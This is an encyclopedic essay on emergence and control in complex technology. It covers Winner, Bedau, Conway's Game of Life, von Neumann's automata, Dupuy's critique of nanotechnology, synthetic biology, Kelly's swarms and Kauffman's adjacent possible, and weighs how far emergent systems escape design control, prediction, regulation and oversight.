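# Emergence and control as rival ways of understanding complex technology

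## What emergence and control mean

Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts has properties or behaviour that no single part has. A lump of gold shines although a single gold atom does not, and a traffic jam can creep backwards along a road while every car drives forwards. Control, in the everyday sense, is the power to make a thing do what one wants and to stop it from doing what one does not want. Philosophers, physicists and engineers have argued for decades about how the two are related, and much of the argument is about whether a machine is out of control if it does things its makers did not plan.

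A quick "yes" rests on an old idea of what it is to make something.

### The ideal of mastery

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) observed that the phrase "out of control" interests only people who think that a thing ought to be under control. Some societies have lived well believing that nature would provide for them. Western Europe instead sought to control nature, and two seventeenth-century philosophers gave the best-known statements of that aim.

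Francis Bacon held in the *First Book of Aphorisms* of his *Novum Organum* (1620) that human knowledge and power come to the same thing, because a person who does not know the cause cannot produce the effect. He concluded that anyone who wants to command nature must first obey it, which means learning how it works. Winner points out how political this programme was. Bacon thought it vulgar to want power in one's own country, more dignified to want power for one's country over others, and noblest to want to extend the rule of the human race over the universe.

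In 1637, René Descartes wanted a practical philosophy to replace the speculative one the schools taught. He argued that if people knew the workings of fire, water, air and the stars as distinctly as they know the crafts of their artisans, they could put this knowledge to use and become, so to speak, "masters and possessors of nature". He had medicine in mind above all. Descartes took for granted that people clearly understand the things they make, and he hoped they could come to understand nature just as clearly.

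Winner divided this confidence into three beliefs: that people know best what they themselves have made, that the things they make are under their firm control, and that technology is neutral, so any good or harm comes from how people use it. The first two describe mastery, the ideal of fully understanding what one makes and having it do exactly what one intended. Winner thought that experience had shaken all three beliefs. Specialists understand only their own segment of the technical world, and large networks need a further layer of technology just to coordinate them. (The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has since gone further and claimed that scientists no longer even aim at mastery.) Winner also found the ideal narrow, because Western writers on technology picture control as a master's one-way command over a slave and make little use of other political ideas such as participation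 or consent.

Much of Winner's evidence concerns ordinary people surrounded by machines that somebody else understands. It leaves open whether an engineer who knows every part and rule of a system can still be surprised by it. Emergence is the main reason to think that even this engineer can be surprised.

### Weak and strong emergence

The physicist Philip Anderson (1972) argued in *More Is Different* that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that scientists need new concepts to understand them. He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including human bodies and brains, but rejected the conclusion his colleagues tended to draw, that someone who knew these laws could work out everything else from them. His most striking example was superconductivity, in which a material carries electric current without resistance. Physicists had every fundamental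 law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did.

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more exact definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). It applies to a system of parts in which a rule fixes how the state of each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule, the starting condition and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule over and over. The position of a single planet circling a star is not weakly emergent, because an astronomer can use a formula to calculate where it will be in a thousand years without working through the days in between.

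Bedau meant this as a fact about systems, not about human slowness. An enormously fast calculator would finish sooner, but it would still have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what one can derive describes the state of our knowledge rather than the world. Bedau also admits that in most cases nobody has proved that no short cut exists, only that nobody has found one. The dispute changes little for a maker who wants to know what a product will do, because on either reading the practical course is to run it and observe the result.

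A property is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts and their rules, even in principle. The usual candidate is consciousness, and *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* notes that the philosopher David Chalmers regards it as a clear case. Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", since the whole would need causal powers that do not come from anything its parts do. He could find no thriving scientific research that relied on it. His later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, leaves open whether consciousness is strongly emergent or people do not yet know enough to explain it. If he is right about the science, the surprises that engineers meet are weakly emergent, which means that they follow from the parts and the rules and that engineers can find them by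 running the system.

### A worked example: the glider

The British mathematician John Conway devised a simple system, the Game of Life, that has become the standard illustration. It is a game without players. Someone chooses a starting pattern on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and the rules do the rest. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and at each step all the cells change together:

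- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

Here is what happens to one pattern of five living cells, the glider, over four steps (# is a living cell):

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
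. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have only one living neighbour, so they die. The other three survive, and two dead cells that have exactly three living neighbours come alive. By step 4 the original shape is back, one row lower and one column to the right.

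The glider is a pattern that travels across cells that only switch on and off. The rules contain nothing about gliders or motion, and a person who had only read them would have little reason to expect either. Richard Guy discovered the glider in 1969 while Conway's group was following the growth of a different pattern. Gliders also form from random starting patterns, which makes them a small case of self-organisation, the formation of order through local interactions without a central plan or director.

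The glider's shape repeats after those four steps, so a glider with empty space ahead of it will be *n* cells further along the diagonal after 4*n* steps. Because this can be predicted without running the game, the flight of a lone glider is not weakly emergent by Bedau's strict definition. It is still emergent in the plain sense, because the pattern travels although no cell moves. Weak emergence applies to harder questions, such as whether a given random scatter of cells will soon produce a glider. In general, one has to run the game to find out. The same is true of the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, which produces debris and gliders for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell, for every possible starting pattern, whether the activity will ever settle.

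Prediction is still possible, but it has to work from observation. Bedau points out that someone who runs many random starts will find that most of them quickly produce a glider, and can measure how often. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) similarly reports that simple models of the game's large-scale behaviour predicted it easily once fitted to simulation data, while a model built up from the cell level failed. Despite the paper's title, this looks like weak emergence by the definition above, since the simulations ran only on the cell rules.

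People can also build with gliders. Some patterns fire off a new glider at regular intervals, and others destroy any glider that hits them. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, and people can arrange these patterns to make the logic gates of a computer. Conway proved that such gates are enough to carry out any computation. In physics, too, Anderson thought that Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered the effect named after him without understanding how superconductivity arises. That effect greatly improved the accuracy of electromagnetic measurements.

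"Emergent" therefore does not mean unpredictable or uncontrollable. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) also separates these ideas. He calls a property emergent if a system has it but its parts do not, and treats unpredictability as a further trait that may or may not come with it. But the glider is an easy case, because the Game of Life is closed to outside accidents and its rules are exact. Most real systems are open, and Bedau concedes that predicting them fully would require knowing every accident in advance, which nobody does. McKenzie counts epidemics, economic instability and political polarisation among the problems of emergence, and thinks that such systems are often hard to control.

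### Design control, prediction, regulation and oversight

Part of the difficulty is the word "control", which Winner noted can mean either dominating a thing or restraining it. People use the word for several abilities, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

Design control is control exercised before use, when the maker specifies the parts and the function they must serve. It draws on what engineers know about how a device does its job and what criteria it has to meet, two of the kinds of design knowledge that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* lists. A maker can have a great deal of design control without being able to predict each outcome. A manufacturer of casino dice, for example, holds every cube to a tight tolerance of size and balance so that nobody can predict which face will come up.

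Prediction means knowing in advance what a system will do, and it is not a form of control, though people often treat it as one. A harbourmaster with a tide table knows the time of high water for any day next year but cannot change it. How well a system can be predicted also depends on the level of detail. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a cell needs exactly two living neighbours to come alive or stay alive. From almost any start, a disorderly mixture of living and dead cells spreads across the grid. An observer can predict the spread but has to run the game to learn which cells will be alive at step 500. McKenzie adds that "predict" has at least three senses in this debate: deducing a property from the parts alone, foretelling a phenomenon before anyone has observed it, and forecasting how a system will change over time.

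Regulation is control during use, by measuring what a system does and correcting it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather or who will open a window. It also needs no data on the molecules of the air. McKenzie discusses this condition under the name "causal closure", which means that people can control some systems at the large scale while knowing nothing about the small scale. A programmer who changes a computer's software reliably changes the state of the hardware, whatever the individual electrons are doing. Bacon's rule that one must know the cause to produce the effect still holds, but the cause may be a temperature or a line of code.

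Oversight is people's ability to observe a system, judge it, intervene in time and answer for the result. People can oversee a system they didn't design and can't fully predict, as a lifeguard does on a crowded beach. A thermostat in an empty house keeps regulating the temperature with no oversight. Talk of runaway machines tends to obscure people's duty to answer for the result. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, who disliked the idea that people are captives of their weapons because it drew attention away from the officials who make the decisions.

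A machine that does something its makers did not plan has gone beyond their design control. Whether it is out of control in a more serious sense depends on whether someone can see what it is doing, tell whether that is acceptable, and correct or stop it before it does harm. A machine can also do exactly what its makers planned and still be impossible to stop, like a firework once someone has lit the fuse.

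The hard cases today are large learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that people write by hand. The most familiar is the large language model, a program that produces text and acquires its abilities as a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside it to fit examples. Its makers are in something like Conway's position when the first glider appeared, except that Conway could state all his rules in a few lines.

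## The claim that science has moved from mastery to uncontrolled processes

Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that engineers are no longer guided by the ideal of mastery, though one would expect them to share it. He developed this argument in the 2000s with a focus on nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. From 2002 the US National Science Foundation promoted a plan to combine nanotechnology with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, called "NBIC convergence". Dupuy worried that the engineers would consider it a success if their products escaped control, whereas many critics worried that the products might escape by accident.

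### Dupuy's argument

The argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that every scientific programme rests on assumptions about the world that no experiment could test. Popper called such a set of assumptions a metaphysical research programme. People can still criticise these assumptions rationally once someone has identified them. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) conclude that the ideas behind a technology deserve scrutiny whether or not anyone ever builds it. They admit that most nanotechnology of their day consisted of new materials, whose main danger was possible toxicity.

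Dupuy looked for the assumptions in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it after the Greek word for a steersman. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger saw it as the last stage of Descartes's project, in which human beings calculate everything in order to govern everything. In *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay for Metanexus, Dupuy calls this reading an error because the cyberneticians also described the human mind as a machine, which is hard to reconcile with human mastery of the universe. For the same reason, French thinkers who wanted to do away with the conscious, self-governing subject borrowed their tools from cybernetics. Dupuy thinks cybernetics both raised and lowered the standing of human beings, since it gives them the power to engineer minds but also makes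 them one more object to reshape.

He sees a similar split between two of the field's leading figures, with Wiener standing for control, mastery and design, and the mathematician John von Neumann for complexity and self-organisation. (Havelange, in a French review of Dupuy's work, notes that the name "cybernetics" suggests command and so badly suits the later "second cybernetics", which studied autonomous systems.) The cyberneticians never worked out how to design a machine that organises itself, and Dupuy thinks nanotechnologists inherited the problem.

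Most histories of nanotechnology begin with a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a chemist writing down a substance and a physicist making it by putting each atom in its place. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that chemists have manipulated matter at the atomic scale for two centuries, so this alone would not call for a new philosophy. They see the new outlook as, at its core, a wish to set off complex processes, and they trace it to a lecture that von Neumann gave in 1948. On their account, engineers who want to make something like a living thing must give it the ability of living things to create what is new, and they will know that they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. Dupuy also quotes the American writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that a technology's power grows with its capacity to surprise. Dupuy describes a sorcerer's apprentice who loses control of his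 magic "by design", whereas the apprentice in the old story loses it by mistake.

Some of Dupuy's own quotations suggest an ambition to control. The motto of the National Science Foundation's report ends with the information technologists, who "can monitor and control it". Damien Broderick, a science writer whom Dupuy treats as a voice of the movement, hoped that human designers would skip the wandering of evolution and "leap straight to design success". Dupuy acknowledges this, and he thinks that nanotechnology is caught in the same contradiction as cybernetics. But in that case the programme contains both the wish for control and the wish for surprise, and he needs further evidence that the wish for surprise is stronger.

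### Acting into nature

Dupuy takes much of his account of the danger from Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist, and quotes her at length. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished making from acting. A carpenter who makes a table knows beforehand what it should look like, and the work ends when the table is finished. To act is to begin something whose outcome nobody can foresee, as people do when they found a political movement or start a quarrel.

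Arendt argued that modern scientists had carried this second capacity out of human affairs and into nature. Scientists once observed nature as they found it, then began using experiments to set conditions and provoke natural processes. Later they learned to release processes that would otherwise have stayed dormant, and eventually to create "natural" processes that would never have existed on earth without them. She warned that some of these processes might be irreversible. To illustrate the attitude, she quoted a scientist who had seriously suggested that he was doing basic research when he did not know what he was doing. Dupuy identifies him as the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

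Arendt's claim and Dupuy's need different evidence. For Arendt, the uncertainty belongs to the process, whatever the scientist wants. She even traced the development to people who had hoped to remove uncertainty from human affairs by treating them as products to be planned and made. Dupuy adds that the engineers want the uncertainty. Unwelcome surprises in the laboratory would therefore support Arendt's claim but not Dupuy's addition. Testing that addition requires finding out what engineers were trying to do, starting with the lecture from which Dupuy and Grinbaum say they learned this.

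### What von Neumann said in 1948

Von Neumann lectured to an audience interested in the brain in Pasadena, California, on 20 September 1948. In the lecture, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he discussed a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells. Each cell fires if enough exciting signals reach it at once and no inhibiting signal does. McCulloch and Pitts had proved that for any behaviour a person can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, some network of this kind can carry it out. The theorem seemed to refute the idea that no mechanism could do what a brain does, because if someone could say exactly what the brain did, some network could do it too.

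Von Neumann accepted the theorem but asked whether anyone could supply the description. It is easy to describe how people recognise a triangle with straight sides, for example. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines or consist only of a patch of shading, and as the list grows, it becomes less clear what belongs on it. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, the ability to see that two shapes are alike in some respect. He could not say whether a full description of that ability would take thousands of volumes or millions. He suggested that the simplest way to describe it might be to set out the connections of the part of the brain that does it, and that any object beyond a certain complexity may be its own simplest description.

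Von Neumann's idea is related to weak emergence but different from it. Bedau's definition concerns short cuts to what a system will do later, while von Neumann wanted a short statement of what a system does at all. For an adding machine, "it adds two numbers" is such a statement, and it is much shorter than the wiring diagram. For the visual brain there may be none, so a person could have the complete diagram and still have no summary of its function. Dupuy is right to see this as important, because it would seriously limit design control. Design begins with a function for the parts to serve, and nobody can write a specification if the function can't be stated without pointing to the finished object.

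Von Neumann drew a different lesson from it. Immediately after the passage on visual analogy, he repeated his belief that scientists needed a new logical theory to understand very complicated automata. He had already sketched two ways it would differ from ordinary logic, which covers only whether a finite chain of steps leads to a result. The new theory would also account for the number of steps, because a real machine has limited time, and for a small chance of error at each step. Without such an advanced theory, he thought it unlikely that anyone could build automata much more complex than those of 1948, so he did not expect engineers who build first and find out afterwards to get very far.

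The lecture also contains the self-reproducing machine, which sounds like the perfect emblem of lost control. Von Neumann's version floats in a reservoir of spare parts and works like this:

- Unit A builds any automaton for which it has instructions.
- Unit B copies instructions.
- Unit C tells A to build and then B to copy, puts the copied instructions inside the new automaton, and releases it.
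- Someone gives the three units a set of instructions that describes the three units themselves. They then build a duplicate that carries the same instructions and can repeat the process.

Von Neumann controlled the machine through its design, since he specified what every unit does and could predict what the whole would do. But he also allowed for surprises. An accidental change in the instructions might produce a machine that still reproduces but makes a different by-product, and above a minimum level of complexity, automata might build others more complex than themselves. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, notes that some accounts neglect his interest in how they could evolve. Dupuy and Grinbaum say he also supposed that this minimum level is the point at which an object becomes simpler than its description, but in the lecture he treated the two ideas separately.

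In the discussion afterwards, von Neumann described how unreliable machines could produce reliable results. A machine that errs once in ten billion operations will make about 100 errors in a problem that takes a trillion. But if three such machines compare results after every operation and continue with the result that at least two share, the chance that they fail to solve the problem correctly falls to about one in 33 million. The biologist Paul Weiss doubted that a designer could provide for every injury a nervous system survives. Von Neumann replied that a designer has to foresee only the kinds of error, just as armour built to resist impacts up to a certain strength will resist them even from guns its maker never imagined.

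Von Neumann is seen as a prophet of uncontrolled technology mainly because of a sentence predicting that the builders of automata will one day be as helpless before their creations as people are before complex natural phenomena. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet (2007), in *Nanomachine*, print it in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words, but they cite page 142 of Dupuy's *The Mechanization of the Mind*. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite the same book and give the remark as reported speech. The remark appears neither in the 1948 lecture nor in the discussion printed with it. Von Neumann may have said something similar elsewhere, but on this evidence the wording is Dupuy's.

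In *Chaos and Control*, the sociologist Kearnes reads the same lecture in the opposite way, arguing that von Neumann was searching for simple laws for controlling complex systems, and calls the result an extreme reductionism. This also goes too far, because von Neumann suspected that logic would have to become more like neurology, much more than neurology would have to become like logic. He seems to have believed both that very complex things resist short description and that people should try to build a theory of them anyway.

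Wiener also fits his assigned role poorly. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, published in Technology and Society, places him among the opponents of mastery and recalls his warnings that owners and managers might use intelligent machines to destroy or degrade jobs on a massive scale. Von Neumann titled one of the later lectures collected in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* "Rigorous Theories of Control and Information". Dupuy identifies two real ideas in cybernetics, one of which survives in the theory of feedback, but he divides them too neatly between the two men.

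### Three kinds of machine

Even if von Neumann did not preach the loss of control, engineers might have come to practise it. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet looked at what nanotechnologists were actually designing, and sorted the results into three kinds:

- A Cartesian machine is an assembly of separate parts, each made for one task. Its designer understands it completely and can predict what it will do.
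- A complex machine has parts whose interactions produce an order that the maker did not lay down. The maker has to build it and run it to learn what it can do.
- A concrete machine works because of its surroundings, and nobody can design it apart from them. The idea comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon.

Simondon's example was a turbine by the engineer Guimbal, with a generator small enough to sit inside a water pipe. A generator that small gets dangerously hot and would be useless in open air, so Guimbal enclosed it in an oil-filled casing and put the casing in the water. The oil lubricates the generator and carries its heat to the casing, and its higher pressure keeps the water out. The water that drives the turbine also carries the heat away from the casing. The faster the turbine spins, the more it stirs both liquids and the better they cool the generator.

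A machine like Guimbal's contains more than its inventor first had in mind, yet it is under better control than a conventional one. Dupuy's argument does not obviously account for this. He reasons that engineers who no longer dictate every detail have given up control, but Guimbal relied on the water for part of his machine's operation and made the machine steadier.

Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous, was the most likely candidate for a builder of complex machines. He imagined tiny "assemblers" that would put molecules together and "replicators" that would copy themselves. Readers soon feared "grey goo", a mass of replicators multiplying without limit. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet nevertheless class him as a Cartesian. In his designs, molecules are rigid building blocks, devices are gears, motors and levers, and a program controls them. After the public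 alarm, he conceded that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating robots and said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". They argue that his removing self-replication from the plan so easily shows he was treating it as one more separate part.

Drexler's critics complained that he had ignored the physics of the molecular scale, where everything jostles constantly and surfaces stick together, so a shrunken factory would not run. The physicist Richard Jones wanted engineers to exploit the jostling, as living cells do, and even to set up experiments in which molecules would evolve under selection. His proposal comes closer to what Dupuy describes, but the engineer would still choose the test that determines which molecules survive. Kearnes observes that researchers who imitate biology spend most of their effort on making their structures stable. He concludes that they seek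 control just as the mechanical school does, although their control is partial and they have to keep renewing it.

The laboratory work that Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet reviewed was mostly Cartesian too. One group of chemists built a molecular "wheelbarrow" and defined a molecular machine as a "molecule responding to the orders of its operator". The wheelbarrow did not move as they had predicted, partly because it bent when it should have stayed rigid. This failure was instructive, and perhaps their most interesting result, but the molecule still had not done what they wanted. In molecular electronics, researchers joined separate components into circuits.

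Dupuy and Grinbaum's own example of engineers harnessing self-organisation is a transistor that scientists in Israel made in 2003 from carbon nanotubes, with DNA as a template. One of the scientists explained that the DNA "will determine where the carbon nanotubes will sit", so the engineers were still putting parts where they belonged, though by unusual means. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet are more impressed by self-assembly in general, where molecules arrange themselves into an ordered whole without outside instruction. But they add that chemists needed great ingenuity to bring it about, that its products did not copy themselves, and that most of them were static. They call most nanomachines of the time "old wine in new flasks".

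Researchers did lack control in many ways, and the philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience*, thinks that they had trouble admitting it. They explained what they saw with theories made for larger or smaller things, and published their successes but not their long struggle to control the phenomena. Years after companies had begun to manufacture carbon nanotubes, researchers were still complaining that no two batches were alike. They would not have complained if they had counted such surprises as successes. Nordmann's evidence fits Arendt's picture of people who start processes they cannot fully foresee, but it does not support Dupuy's claim about researchers' motives.

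### Synthetic biology and what came after

Synthetic biology, the attempt to build or rebuild living things by engineering methods, is a second test. Dupuy saw it as a project to make life from scratch, and he dwelt on a statement issued by leading researchers at Ilulissat, Greenland, in 2007. They called for "the construction or redesign" of biological components that do not exist in nature, and expected an organism with an artificial genome within a few years. Construction and redesign are the aims of people who want design control. The field's best-known programme was even more explicitly Cartesian. In the early 2000s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to assemble a catalogue of standard parts, stretches of DNA with known functions and matching ends, which a designer could join as an electronics engineer joins components.

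Cells have proved harder to engineer than circuit boards. A part that works well in one cell, or next to one neighbouring part, may behave differently in another, so biologists often build many variants, measure them all and keep the best. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided. Six years later its researchers had cut a genome down to roughly the minimum a cell needs to live and grow at a useful rate in the laboratory. It had 473 genes, and they did not know what 149 of them, nearly a third, did. Making a living thing with so many unexplained genes is far from mastery, but the researchers treated those genes as a problem to solve.

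Nanotechnology came to deal mostly with materials, electronics and medicine, and Drexler's assemblers played no part in it. The fatty particles that carry the mRNA in Covid-19 vaccines are among its most familiar products. They form by self-organisation when the ingredients mix. Manufacturers regulate the mixing closely and test each batch so that the particles come out the same every time.

### Practice, ambition or interpretation

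The claim that science has moved from mastery to uncontrolled processes is largely wrong about practice in these two fields. Engineers did come to rely on processes they had not specified step by step, but they still judged the results by purposes they had set beforehand and treated most surprises as faults. Dupuy and Grinbaum wrote of "the engineers of the future" and of "an ambition or a dream", so evidence from the laboratories of 2005 could not refute them, but there has been little since then to support them.

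Some people did have this ambition. The chemist George Whitesides predicted in 1995 that manufacturers would come to use machines and materials that "virtually make themselves", and Kelly welcomed technology that its makers could not control. But an engineer may be willing to leave open how a result is achieved, or what the result is. A plant breeder does not decide which genes will make a potato resist blight, but wants it to resist blight and will throw away the plants that don't. Whitesides and Jones were prepared to be surprised by how a result was achieved, but Dupuy's thesis requires engineers who are glad to be surprised by the result itself, and he names few apart from Kelly.

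The rest is interpretation. No experiment could show that the NBIC convergence rests on von Neumann's view of complexity, and Dupuy, following Popper, would not expect one to. His reading does draw attention to something the ideal of mastery leaves out, which is that people may one day build things whose function they can state only by pointing to the thing itself. But his interpretation must also fit the facts about what engineers count as success, which anyone can check against what they build and what they throw away.

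### Dupuy and Grinbaum's remedy

Their practical advice does not depend on anyone's motives, since unwanted surprises need handling too. They begin it by attacking the precautionary principle. In a French law of 1995, the principle is roughly that a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment.

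Dupuy and Grinbaum ask how a precautionary measure can be proportionate to damage of unknown size. They also think the precautionary principle mistakes the kind of uncertainty involved, because it assumes that people know what they do not know and could find it out by further research. Sometimes people are unaware of their ignorance, so they cannot tell whether the principle applies. Sometimes research uncovers complications that leave everyone less certain than before. Complex systems may also have tipping points, at which a long record of safety ends abruptly. Cost-benefit analysis is of little use far from a tipping point and becomes meaningless near one.

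Their last objection is that people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it, so better information may not persuade them. They cite the English researcher David Fleming, who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution.

The question about proportion is the weaker challenge, because a government can require tests before a product goes on sale without knowing how much harm the product might do. The point about unrecognised ignorance is harder to answer, but it is a problem for every method of managing risk, including theirs.

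They propose what they call ongoing normative assessment. Through research and public debate, people should form an image of the future that is attractive enough to want and credible enough to make them act so that it comes true, or an image of a catastrophe that is repulsive and credible enough to make them prevent it. The assessment is "ongoing" because people's reactions change the future, so each forecast needs revising. It is "normative" because people must also keep revising the standards by which they judge the results.

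The reasoning depends on forecasts that affect what they forecast. For example, a traffic jam might be 12 kilometres long if nobody mentions it, but a forecast of *x* kilometres might lead enough drivers to avoid the road that the jam shrinks to 12 − *x*/2. A forecast of 12 would then be wrong, because the jam would be 6 kilometres long, while a forecast of 8 would be right. Dupuy and Grinbaum want forecasters to look for a forecast that remains true after people react to it, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

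Catastrophes are a problem here because a forecast of disaster that everyone believes and acts on will turn out false. Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that people should treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future while giving it a vanishingly small weight, which they insist is not a probability. Their model is Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack was inevitable and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. This is a sensible attitude for a police chief, but it is much less useful as a procedure because Dupuy and Grinbaum do not settle who should choose the image of the future or how anyone would know that the weight was right.

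Their advice also assumes that people can still prevent an outcome they have come to fear. A society that can do this still has the part of control that matters most in an emergency, even if its engineers no longer know exactly what they are making.

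## The case for giving up control

Other writers have welcomed the trend that alarmed Dupuy. They think people who insist on controlling complex systems often get worse results than people who give up some control, and some add that the control was largely an illusion.

### Kelly's swarms

Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, published *Out of Control* in 1994. In its second chapter, *Hive Mind*, he describes two ways to organise a large number of parts. In a clock or on an assembly line, steps happen in a fixed order. In a beehive or a brain, thousands of parts act at once, each following its own rules and responding to its surroundings without central control. Kelly calls the second kind a swarm and admits that every real system mixes the two.

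Unlike a clockwork machine, which can adjust only to changes its designer foresaw, a swarm can adjust to new ones because some of its parts can die or change while the whole carries on. With so many parts, small failures usually do little harm. Swarms also produce novelty, since a small cause can have a large effect and their parts can combine in enormously many ways. Kelly's best example was the Internet, which then had about 17 million computers. He thought its users had made a good trade by accepting computer worms and local breakdowns in return for a network that would not fail as a whole.

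He is just as frank about the drawbacks. Swarms waste effort, as a frog does when it lays thousands of eggs to get a couple of surviving offspring. Nobody can predict them in detail, trace an event in them to a single cause, or command them. Kelly overstates this last point when he writes, "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control." People use gliders in the Game of Life to carry signals, and Kelly himself compares the person who guides a swarm to a shepherd, who uses the sheep's fear of wolves to gather them with a dog. The shepherd controls the flock without giving each sheep instructions.

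Swarms also take time to get going. An ecologist with every prairie species available still can't assemble a prairie in an afternoon, because the species have to establish themselves among one another. In his last chapter, *The Nine Laws of God*, Kelly concludes that the only way to make a complex system that works is to start with a simple one that works, then add modules that can each operate independently. He expects attempts to install a market economy or an intelligence all at once to fail. A cautious engineer could agree with all of this, since testing each piece before adding the next is also a good way to keep control.

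Kelly would use conventional machines, which he calls "clockware", for jobs that demand supreme control, and "swarmware" for jobs that demand supreme adaptability. He notes that surprises are fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in an air traffic control system. He also bet that people who build autonomous robots will sacrifice some adaptability to stop the robots from going off on their own. A summary of *Out of Control* on his website says people should give their machines guidelines and "relinquish some of our total control", which is much milder than the book's title suggests.

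Kelly's rule is less helpful for a job that demands both control and adaptability. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft apart without fail, but they must also cope with thunderstorms, closed runways and pilots who mishear them. Kelly expects most jobs to go to hybrids of clock and swarm systems, but he doesn't explain how a designer should decide which parts of a job to give to each.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a different objection in a review also titled *Out of Control* (Mitchell, 1995). She wrote that Kelly made the causes at work in a swarm sound like a special kind of causation, beyond ordinary logic. She shared his wonder at ant colonies and brains, but thought he had left out science's goal of finding the mechanisms behind them. If she is right, some of what Kelly asks people to accept as uncontrollable may only be unexplained so far. He can reply that people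 don't have to wait for the explanation, because growers improved tomatoes long before anyone knew how a tomato cell works. In June 2026, Kelly wrote in *Still Out of Control* that the benefits of decentralised systems had become much clearer since he published *Out of Control*.

### Kauffman and the uses nobody can list

Kelly bases his argument on how swarms behave. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that no one could fully control the living world, because no one can even list what might happen in it.

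An astronomer who predicts the path of a planet knows beforehand every position and speed the planet could have, and uses the laws of motion to find out which of them it will have. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm*, argue that biologists have no such list for evolution. Organisms keep acquiring new things to do, and each brings new quantities that matter. Blood pressure, for example, became important only once there were hearts. Their favourite example is the swim bladder, the organ that allows many fish to hover at one depth:

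1. Some early fish had lungs and breathed air with them.
2. Water got into some of these lungs and left a sac that held both water and air.
3. The proportion of air to water now had something to do with whether the fish would sink or rise, so the sac had a possible second use.
4. Natural selection favoured fish in which the sac served this use well, and the lung became a swim bladder.
5. A worm or a bacterium could now evolve to live in swim bladders, although selection had not shaped them to be anyone's home.

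A working swim bladder contains gas, not a mixture, but the argument depends only on a breathing organ having become an organ for floating. Kauffman calls the possibilities one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Each step changes which steps are possible next, since nothing could live in a swim bladder before swim bladders existed.

Nobody could have deduced the second use of the lung from the first. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, a 2026 interview in Noema magazine, Kauffman applies the same reasoning to manufactured things. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight cannot deduce that it will crack a coconut. He concludes that the uses of a thing cannot be listed, ranked or derived from one another. Without a list of possible outcomes, people can't assign probabilities to them, so they can't properly calculate the risk.

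An obvious objection is that the block's ability to crack a coconut follows from its weight and hardness, even if it doesn't follow from its use as a paperweight. Kauffman and Roli can answer that a use is always a use for somebody. Weight and hardness help only if there are coconuts nearby and someone who wants to open one, so a complete list of the block's uses would have to cover every creature, want and object that will ever surround it. This is a much better argument than the one about paperweights, and it applies to many products. For example, Pfizer developed sildenafil for heart disease but ended up selling it as Viagra, after men in the early trials reported erections as an unexpected side effect.

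But the drug remained under control despite the surprise. Pfizer had to run new trials and win approval for the new use before it could sell the drug. When future uses can't all be listed in advance, designers lose some control because they can't provide for uses they haven't thought of. Regulators lose less, since they can respond to a new use when it appears, provided someone notices it before the harm is done.

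Kauffman says that people can "guide and constrain but not command and entail", and he recommends restraint and a system of many overlapping authorities. He sees great promise in using AI to monitor ecosystems, but he doubts that it could predict the new kinds of possibility that evolution creates.

Kauffman's metaphysics is more ambitious than his advice, since he believes that life, with its functions and purposes, is strongly emergent. In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, Van der Merwe grants this for the sake of argument and asks whether the rest of the theory is consistent with it. One difficulty is that Kauffman and his co-author Philip Clayton once gave five physical conditions that together are enough for purposes to arise, but the fifth, "choice and action", already involves purpose. If Kauffman replaced it with something purely physical, he would be explaining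 purpose by physics after all.

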